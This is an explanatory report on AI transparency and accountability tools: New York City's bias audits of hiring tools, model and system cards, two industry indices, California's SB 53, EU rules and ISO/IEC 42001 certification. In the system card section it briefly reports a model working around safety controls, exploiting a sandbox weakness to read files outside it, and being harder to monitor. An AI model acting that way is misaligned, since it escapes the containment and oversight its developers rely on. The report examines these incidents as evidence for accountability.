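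Enforcement may have become tougher since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive DCWP, with more money and staff, under its new commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, though it is describing the agency's work in general rather than this law in particular. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page listed no amended rule, so employers were apparently still deciding for themselves whether the law covered them.

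### The case for a narrow measure

Defenders of the law can argue that a narrow measure is better than a vague one. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, which is what accountants mean by reliable criteria, and a regulator can check the arithmetic without seeing the model. The Comptroller's staff could find faults that DCWP had missed partly because the rule spells out what an audit must contain, whereas it would be much harder to catch a Canadian department giving a poor answer about its consultations. Several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues wanted a mandatory standard metric, though one added that it must suit its purpose. The same auditor saw the law as a first attempt that was bound to be flawed but had to come before better ones. Wright and colleagues also see some value in making employers measure their results and ask whether they need the tools.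 One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

This is a good reason to have a formula, but the formula does not specify which data to use. An employer may limit the data to certain periods or regions, as long as the summary explains why. If the employer has too little historical data, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP set no requirements. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race and sex from their names, which the rules forbid, and one client with no data on sex assumed a 50/50 split. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes more broadly that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

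Even honestly reported ratios need careful interpretation. If a tool selects 28 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.70, and a standard test gives about a 7% chance of a gap at least this large if the tool treats both groups alike. If it selects 280 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio is the same, but chance alone would almost never produce such a gap. To compare employers, readers also need to know the number of applicants and where the data came from.

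### What the ratio says about the employer

At best, the ratio describes how a tool sorted a particular set of applicants. It does not show whether the people selected were better at the job or whether interviewers treated them fairly afterwards. The required calculations also leave out age and disability.

The ratio may not describe the employer's own applicants. Employers that use the same tool may pool their data and rely on one audit, provided each has contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. The rule sets no minimum contribution. Suppose the employer with the ratio of 0.70 adds its 200 applicants to a pool in which other employers selected 342 of 900 women and 360 of 900 men. Together, the employers selected 370 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.925.

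Pooling can also make fair results look bad. The employers need not be hiring for the same kind of job, so one may be far more selective than another:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 420 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 0.43 |

Neither employer selects men at a higher rate than women. The pooled ratio is low only because most of the women applied to the employer that rejects nearly all applicants. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, which helps in judging a tool across many employers, but it makes the result a worse guide to any one employer.

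Outsiders could judge an employer's conduct better by how it responded to a bad result, but the law does not require it to disclose whether it changed the tool, dropped it or carried on as before. Publishing a ratio of 0.70 may be better evidence of honesty than publishing one of 0.95, because the lower ratio could help anyone who wants to sue the employer, unless the employer simply had poor legal advice. Yearly reports could show whether the ratio improved, but the employer has to post only the latest summary and the city keeps no archive. Outsiders have to save the old reports themselves, as researchers at the ACLU began doing in 2023.

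## Model documentation and the indices that score companies on it

New York City tells employers which number to publish about a hiring tool, but AI developers have had much more freedom over what they publish about their models. The leading developers publish a great deal. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits, and a system card does the same for a whole AI product. For both, the developer usually runs most of the tests, chooses which results to report and writes the document. Two indices score companies partly on what they disclose.

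### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed the model card in 2019. They intended it to run to a page or two, and wrote examples for a model that detected smiles in photographs and another that detected toxic comments. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) lists the card's nine headings, which cover basic facts about the model, its intended use, relevant factors, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical issues, and remaining warnings and advice. Factors are the groups and conditions that might affect performance. Mitchell and her colleagues wanted results reported separately for each one, so that a good average could not hide a high error rate for, say, older women.

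Many developers adopted the card but left much of it blank. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. Many of these models came from small teams, but large companies leave gaps too. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers of frontier models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI.

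A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its filters, tools and built-in instructions, so the leading companies began to write system cards, which cover these too. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. The cards have since grown very long, and much of the added text is about dangers that the 2019 headings did not cover, such as help with biological weapons.

### One card, part by part

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks risky tasks in biology and computer security. Mythos 5.1 blocks fewer of these tasks, and Anthropic restricts it to vetted customers.

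The table takes one or two claims from each part of the card. It labels a claim "outsider" if a member of the public or an ordinary customer could check it, "access" if checking it would require restricted models, test questions or company records, and "trust" if readers have little choice but to believe Anthropic.

| Part of the card | Claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anthropic's web crawler obeys website owners' instructions | Outsider: website owners can look at their own server logs |
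| Training data | The data mix public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models | Trust |
| Crowd workers | The platforms that supply them pay fairly | Access to contracts and payments |
| Biological risk | The model scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221 | Access to the questions, and perhaps to a version without safeguards |
| Biological risk | The model cannot stand in for a world-leading weapons specialist | Trust in the evidence, though anyone can criticise the reasoning |
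| Automated research | The model has not doubled the pace of Anthropic's own AI progress | Trust, with some support from outside tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models |
| Cybersecurity | Mythos 5.1 does much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests | Access to Mythos 5.1 |
| Harmful requests | The model responds badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models | Outsider, roughly, by trying similar requests on Fable 5.1; access to Anthropic's prompts for an exact repeat |
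| Agents | Mythos 5.1 resists malicious instructions hidden in its inputs better than any earlier Claude model on an outside benchmark | Access to Mythos 5.1 |
| Alignment | The model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses | Access to Anthropic's internal logs |
| Model welfare | In interviews, the model describes its circumstances in mildly positive terms | Outsider: the questions are in an appendix, though nobody is sure what the answers mean |
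| Capabilities | The model set new records on several third-party benchmarks | Outsider, where the benchmark is public |

The claims that outsiders can check most easily are largely the ones that help sell the product. For most of the important safety claims, outsiders need access or have to trust the company, and Anthropic acknowledges that it ran most of the evaluations itself. Even a small percentage can be hard to interpret without the underlying records. For example, 0.01% of 100 million monitored responses would be 10,000 responses.

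Anthropic also chose many of the criteria. It treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. It has also decided for itself to drop a test of whether the model can design DNA that evades screening. Its reason, which may be a good one, is that it doubts the results show whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

The card is still useful to a critical reader because it includes disagreement and bad news. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four. An outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents in its cybersecurity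 evaluations had made it less certain.

When a company publishes the reasoning behind its assessment, other people can challenge it. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November with a card in much the same order, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card part by part. One section, headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", disputes Anthropic's assessment of the danger from automated research, which the company calls Autonomy Threat Model 2.

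### Late, missing and corrected cards

A card can help people decide whether to use a model only if it exists when they make that decision. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. In 2026 OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. Like New York's employers, these companies largely decided for themselves when the duty to publish applied to them.

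Cards also contain mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and added a list of corrections two days later. Most were small, such as figures with the wrong model's name, but one changed the alignment risk given in the summary from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. Until then, anyone who read only the summary got the wrong answer to perhaps the most important question in the document. The dated list counts in Anthropic's favour, since the company could have replaced the file without telling anyone.

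### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Reading a 200-page card from every company is more than most people can manage. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT therefore reduce each company's disclosures to a score out of 100. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the third and latest edition. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.)

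A company's score is the number of indicators, out of 100, on which it discloses enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

The team asked 23 companies to each submit a report on its flagship model, and seven did. The team wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources. The remaining ten have no score. They include Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, which declined to take part. A company can therefore sometimes avoid a bad score by not taking part.

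Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores, and many followed up with emails and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and scores rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

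This right of reply corrects errors and can bring out new information, but it favours companies that have staff to spare for it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort considerably influences scores. For the six companies that sent no report, the team also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. The agent found more than the human researchers on an average of 13 indicators per company, and less on eight. The team combined both sets of findings, but because each search often missed information that the other found, some zeros may still reflect published information that both missed.

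| Edition | Developers scored | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (the BigCode project) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

In 2025 companies disclosed least about what goes into a model, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their model's capabilities when they released it, but only four did the same for its risks, and only three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data, and a model that has already seen the questions may score too high.

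IBM's customers help explain its score of 95. It sells mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products and so want to know more about it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one.

### Why the average fell

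Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score in the 2025 results was 17 points lower than a year earlier. However, several things changed at once.

The first was the test, in which only nine indicators stayed the same, 36 were adapted and 55 were new. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms that the researchers deliberately made several indicators harder to meet. Previously, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". Now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A few indicators became easier. For instance, companies now have to disclose only their five largest data sources instead of all.

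The set of companies scored also changed. Nine developers appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by about six points, from 55 to 49. Large falls at Mistral (37 points) and Meta (29) outweighed gains at IBM (31) and Writer (16). The five developers that dropped out had averaged 63 in 2024, and the four newcomers averaged about 22 in 2025. As a result, the overall average fell nearly three times as much as the average for the nine developers scored in both years.

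Fewer companies also submitted reports in 2025. All 14 developers had done so in 2024, when they could earn points by disclosing new information in them. Anthropic and Mistral were among them but did not submit reports in 2025, which may explain part of the decline in their scores.

Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Changes in rank are better evidence than the average, because all the companies in an edition face the same indicators. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last. Both submitted reports in 2025, so missing reports do not explain their falls.

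### The AI Safety Index

A company earns a point on the transparency index for disclosing how much risk it will accept, however high that level is. The AI Safety Index instead asks experts whether a company's practices are any good. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's two-page summary gives the grades:

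| Domain | Indicators | Best grade | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | F |
| Existential safety (plans for controlling very advanced AI) | 4 | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | D- |

The institute collected public material, such as model cards, research papers and benchmark results, up to 3 June 2026, and sent the companies a survey about matters they rarely discuss in public. Seven experts then read the evidence and graded each domain, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The final grade is an average of the experts' grades.

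Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, which starts at 2.3 on the usual American scale. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index comes closer than the transparency index to judging the organisation, because the panel considered some conduct as well as documents. It gave Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but objected that the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. On the transparency index, a published whistleblowing policy earns its point regardless of how the company treats dissent. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development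 if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding.

Readers cannot easily check grades that rest on judgement. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seven experts broadly agreed or whether a C came from a mixture of Bs and Ds. Different experts might well have given different grades on the same evidence. Two of the seven, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, sharply criticise the industry in quotations beside the results. Readers should know this, but it doesn't make the two experts' grades wrong, and a critic has less reason to be lenient than an auditor whom the company pays.

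The evidence is also thin for companies that disclose little. The index's recommendations for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are word-for-word identical. The recommendations are to publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and to do more than defer to Chinese regulation. An F for a secretive company may reflect bad practices or a lack of evidence about its practices.

### What the law adds

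Until recently, a developer could skip a model card or write a misleading one without breaking any law specific to AI. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, changed that on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

By the time a covered developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons. They may redact trade secrets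 and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

The Act prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their framework. The Act excuses false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue.

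"Catastrophic" here means causing roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The rule would cover statements about biological weapons in Anthropic's September card, but probably not those about crowd workers' pay or the model's factual accuracy.

Under European Union rules, regulators can get more of this information than the public. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, includes a standard documentation form. The form covers the model's size and design, the sources of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. These are the facts that companies most often withhold from the transparency index. Signatories must give some of the answers to businesses that build on the model, and others to the EU's AI Office or national regulators on request.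 Wan and colleagues point out that the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the form, although the AI Act itself requires a public summary of the training data.

By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed, though they must still comply with the Act if they offer their models in Europe. Penalties took effect in August 2026, and a company that gives the AI Office incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

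Liability makes a company's published statements more believable because the company can now be penalised for lying, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to halt training when a model passes a numerical threshold. The safety index panel criticised several frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds. SB 53 also lets a company abandon a commitment if it publishes the change and its reasons in time.

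### When the more candid company looks worse

A high disclosure score shows that a company has published a lot. To treat it as evidence of good conduct, one would have to assume that well-run companies publish more than badly run ones. There is some sense in this, because a company that never tests for a risk has no results to publish. But the number of problems that a company reports also depends on how hard it looks and how willing it is to tell people:

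problems published = problems that occurred × share noticed × share published.

Suppose a careful company has 10 serious incidents, notices 80% of them and publishes every one it notices, so the public hears of eight. A careless company has 40, notices 25% of them and publishes 20% of those, so the public hears of two. Anyone who counted only published incidents would prefer the careless company.

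Something similar can happen in the press. OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gonzales (2026) made this central to *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on why the model was controversial. The criticism was fair, because monitoring a model's written reasoning is one way to catch misbehaviour, but a competitor that had never measured this would have avoided it.

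An admission that hurts the company, such as a New York employer publishing a low impact ratio, is usually better evidence of honesty than a favourable result. It is weaker evidence if the news was likely to leak anyway. Admitting a danger, such as a model being hard to monitor, does not reduce it.

Old documents can be more informative about a company's conduct than new ones, because readers can compare what the company promised with what it did later. The safety index panel could criticise four companies for retreating from their pledges to pause only because the pledges were public.

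## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI companies

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing work with AI, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Developers write their own system cards, but to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company must let an auditor from a private certifier interview its staff and read records that the public never sees. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) calls the certificate "AI's first global trust mark" and names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders.

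The auditor examines the company's management system, the policies, roles, records and reviews it uses to control its work with AI. A certificate is therefore evidence about the company's procedures, but only indirect evidence about any model or about whether the company follows those procedures when doing so is expensive.

### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and a certified organisation must meet all of them:

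| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out who has a stake in its AI and what they need, and set the boundaries of the management system |
| 5. Leadership | Have top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Decide which risks are acceptable, assess AI risks, choose how to treat them and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide money and skilled people, and keep documents under control |
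| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned risk assessments, treatments and impact assessments, and keep the results |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and report to top managers |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures, deal with their causes and keep improving |

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same outline as the standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so many companies can extend a management system they already run.

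Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with risks. The nine groups of controls cover policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of an AI system, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. The life cycle group is the largest, with nine controls that range from setting goals for responsible development to keeping event logs. Most controls are a sentence or two long.

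A company does not have to apply all 38 controls in Annex A. Google Cloud tells customers on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The company assesses its risks, selects the controls it needs, and compares its selection with Annex A to check for anything it missed. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls and explains why each one was included or left out. A company that trains its own models could hardly justify leaving out the controls on data, but one that only uses a bought chatbot might leave out several on development. Companies can also add controls of their own.

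The statement of applicability would be very useful to outsiders because it shows what a company decided not to do and why. But companies do not have to publish it, and the certificate gives only its version number.

### From application to renewal

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which covers AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board, reproduces most of both standards in the form it uses to assess certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

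The company first proposes a scope, which sets out the activities, sites and AI systems that the certificate will cover. The company chooses which systems to put forward, but the certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to them.

The certifier also asks before the audit whether the company will withhold anything, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the auditors judge that they cannot do an adequate audit without this material, the audit must wait until they get access. Otherwise it goes ahead, and the certifier does not have to state on the certificate what the auditors did not see.

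In stage 1 the auditors read the documents that describe the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2, which they may postpone or cancel. In stage 2 they check whether the system works in practice and whether the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They interview staff, watch people work and sample records. The company knows the dates beforehand, can object to particular auditors, and normally provides a guide to accompany each auditor.

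An auditor who finds that the company has not met a requirement records a nonconformity. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can do its job, so the company must correct it and the certifier must verify the correction before granting the certificate. For a minor one, the certifier need only accept the company's plan to correct it, so a company can be certified before it has fixed every small fault. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

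The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return for a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, the first within 12 months. A surveillance audit does not have to cover the whole management system, but it always includes complaints, recent changes, the company's internal audits and its response to earlier nonconformities. In the third year the auditors review the whole system and the certifier decides whether to renew. Certifiers can also visit unannounced to investigate a complaint. They must suspend the certificate if the company refuses its regular audits, or seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements.

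The company receives a written report of each audit. Nearly everything in it is confidential unless the company agrees to release it.

### Who checks the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, came out in July 2025. It requires each auditor to have at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. An auditor could meet these conditions without having trained a large model. Members of a team can pool their technical knowledge, but presumably few people both understand how a frontier developer works internally and want to work as certification auditors.

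Conflict-of-interest rules bar a certifier from acting as a consultant to its client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. They also bar it from carrying out the client's internal audits or outsourcing the certification audit. The client still chooses and pays the certifier, and can switch to another at renewal.

Certifiers also have to allow enough time for each audit. The final draft of the ISO/IEC standard based this time on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, with adjustments for other factors. The adjustments matter because a small team can build a dangerous system.

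A national accreditation body assesses the certifier against both sets of rules, and its assessors watch the certifier's auditors at work. On the Indian accreditation form, the certifier writes next to each clause which of its documents satisfies it, and an assessor marks yes or no and adds comments. UKAS, the British accreditor, gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to the British Standards Institution (BSI) in January 2026. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, explains that the Standards Council of Canada had already accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, eight months before the final version of that standard came out, so the earliest certificates came from auditors who did not yet have to meet the final AI-specific rules.

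A company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited certifier, so readers should look for the accreditor's name as well as the certifier's.

### One scope, line by line

AWS has published more about its certificate than most leading developers. The table combines its announcements with AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*.

| Line | AWS's certificate | What to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business | The rest of Amazon is outside |
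| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The audit does not test compliance with the law |
| Activities | Four services, as announced in 2024: Bedrock (access to AI models), Q Business (an office assistant), Textract (reading scanned documents) and Transcribe (speech to text) | Other AWS services were outside, including Rekognition, which can analyse faces |
| Sites | The announcement lists none, but the certificate must give a location | An office outside the scope can follow different procedures |
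| Certifier | Schellman Compliance, LLC | Schellman also certified Anthropic |
| Accreditor | ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), in the United States | ANAB vouches for Schellman's competence, not for AWS |
| Dates | Certificate announced in November 2024, first surveillance audit in November 2025 | Renewal is due around November 2027 |
| Result | No findings in the first surveillance audit | Auditors worked from samples and did not have to review the whole system |

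AWS presents the clean surveillance audit as further assurance that it runs its AI services responsibly. That is reasonable for its procedures for the four services. However, the certificate does not cover how Anthropic and other developers trained the models that customers use through Bedrock.

Certificates are worded more carefully than announcements. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products or services. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere goes further and states that none of the company's products are certified, even those within the scope. The certificate is valid from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 and is based on version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, which the company finished in June 2025.

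Certified companies must not imply that a certifier has approved a product. Google comes close to this when it writes that Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app "are certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant". Its statement also does not mention Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models, so a reader cannot tell whether the certification covers decisions about training and release. Microsoft similarly describes its certificate as one for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. Mastermind issued that certificate, and the International Accreditation Service accredited Mastermind.

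Anthropic makes its certificate available through its Trust Center. Its public registry entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), describes the standard but gives no scope, sites or certifier. Public sources conflict on whether OpenAI has a certificate. CEPA names the company as a holder, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists other security and privacy audits and not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have obtained the certificate later, or left it off a page about security and privacy. Certifiers must disclose on request whether a given certificate is valid and what it covers, and some, including Schellman, have a searchable directory.

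### One control, from text to evidence

Control A.6.2.4 concerns testing. It requires an organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, and to specify criteria for using those methods. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. Suppose that a developer worries that its chatbot will give people instructions for making weapons. The evidence would build up like this:

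1. The company records the danger in its risk assessment. In its statement of applicability, it includes the control and gives this risk as the reason.
2. It writes a procedure that sets out which tests every new model must take, what result counts as a pass and who may approve a release. The auditors read the procedure in stage 1.
3. In stage 2 an auditor picks several recent releases and asks for the test plan, the dated results and the approval for each. The auditor also interviews someone who ran the tests, and might watch the release software reject a model that has no results on file.
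4. If one release has no results, the auditor records a nonconformity. The company must find the cause, perhaps a manager who was able to skip the step, and show that it has dealt with it.

A well-written procedure would not satisfy an auditor who found that staff ignored it. This check is an advantage over Canada's impact assessments, where nobody has to compare the answers with the records. The second step is weak because the company sets the pass mark.

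Suppose company A releases a model only if it gives dangerous instructions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 test attempts, while company B allows up to 5 in 100. A's managers break their rule by releasing a model that fails 2 times in 10,000, and the auditor records a nonconformity. B releases a model that fails 4 times in 100, which is within its limit. B's model gives dangerous instructions 200 times as often as A's, but B conforms to the standard if its managers formally accepted the remaining risk and kept the required records.

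ISO/IEC 42001 is designed to let each company set its own AI objectives and risk criteria. Clause 6 requires each organisation to define how it tells acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. ISO/IEC 42006 defines an AI management system as the parts of an organisation that set its AI policies and objectives, along with the processes for achieving them.

The auditors do have some power to object. They must check that the risk assessment adequately reflects what the company does and that the company has identified the controls it needs. If B had promised in its AI policy to put safety before speed, the auditors could ask how a 5% limit fits that promise. But B could respond by rewriting the policy, and the standard sets no maximum failure rate.

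### The certifiers' case

The certificate's strongest advocates tend to be people who sell it. DEKRA (2025), a testing company that had just received accreditation from ANAB, promised customers "independent proof" that their AI programmes meet rigorous requirements for safety, security and transparency. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory calls the standard "a common, credible yardstick" and warns against cheap certificates from unaccredited competitors. Their case has some merit despite their commercial interest.

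A certified company has to assign responsibility for each part of its AI work, so after an accident it is harder for everyone to claim that someone else was responsible. It also has to keep records, which an auditor, regulator or court may later need to find out what managers knew when they approved a release.

The best argument for certification is probably that a certified company must look for the cause when something goes wrong, as well as repair the damage. At the next visit, the auditors check whether the repair worked. Neither a system card nor a New York bias audit requires this.

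Preparing for certification can be useful too. Sartoretto reports that the Canadian pilot showed the need for inventories of AI systems and records of where their data came from. A company that does not know which AI systems it runs cannot manage their risks. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a certified video company, told CEPA that standards gave it "structure around AI-specific risk management, data security, and privacy". He benefits if others respect the certificate, but he is also in a position to know what changed.

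None of this shows that certified companies cause less harm. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be good evidence, but the standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and environmental management (ISO 14001) have a much longer record to study.

It is also hard to estimate how well the certificate separates careful companies from careless ones. This depends on how often careless companies fail, but applicants get time to correct their faults, and certifiers do not have to publish refusals. If most companies that persist eventually pass, the certificate mainly shows that a company was willing to spend the money and effort. The audit reports would be more informative because they would show how many nonconformities the auditors found and how serious they were.

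### Fast-changing systems and missing ones

AI products change much faster than the audit cycle. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, so all three could fall between two yearly audits. A safeguard can also fail and be fixed without an auditor noticing, and one gap in Anthropic's safeguards lasted eleven months.

Defenders can reply that the auditors check how the company releases models, and that a good release process can handle many models. The company must also tell its certifier without delay about matters that could affect the management system. The examples in the rules are changes of ownership, key managers, sites, scope and major processes. They do not include a new model with more dangerous abilities, although such a model could suddenly make an old process inadequate. The reply is therefore more convincing for a company that transcribes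 speech than for one whose next model may have abilities that its safeguards were not designed to handle.

The certificate also does not assess individual systems. CEPA points out that it cannot guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. Certifiers sometimes state the limits of their work more bluntly. EY CertifyPoint's *Google GDC ISO 22301 Certificate* (2025), issued under a separate standard on keeping a business running in an emergency, warns that it is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation, because the certifier worked from samples.

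This is a limit of the method, not a fault in the auditors' work, and other checks can partly make up for it. The Canadian pilot, for example, reviewed individual AI products as well as management systems. Sartoretto calls ISO/IEC 42001 "intentionally general" and reports that in riskier settings it needs a companion scheme specific to the industry. Such a scheme, which food safety and forestry already have, gives auditors criteria they can test and rules on how many items to sample. A companion scheme for frontier AI could set the maximum failure rate, which company B was free to choose, if experts could agree on one.

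Companies can also leave some of their AI systems out of the certification. A developer could certify its customer chatbot but exclude the stronger models that its own researchers use. The certificate would be accurate, but a reader who took it as a judgement on the whole company would make the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe.

### The European quality-management standard

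Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, to have a quality management system. The standard written for this requirement is EN 18286:2026, which was called prEN 18286 as a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, when the European Commission's decision on it appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators now presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, a presumption that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring.

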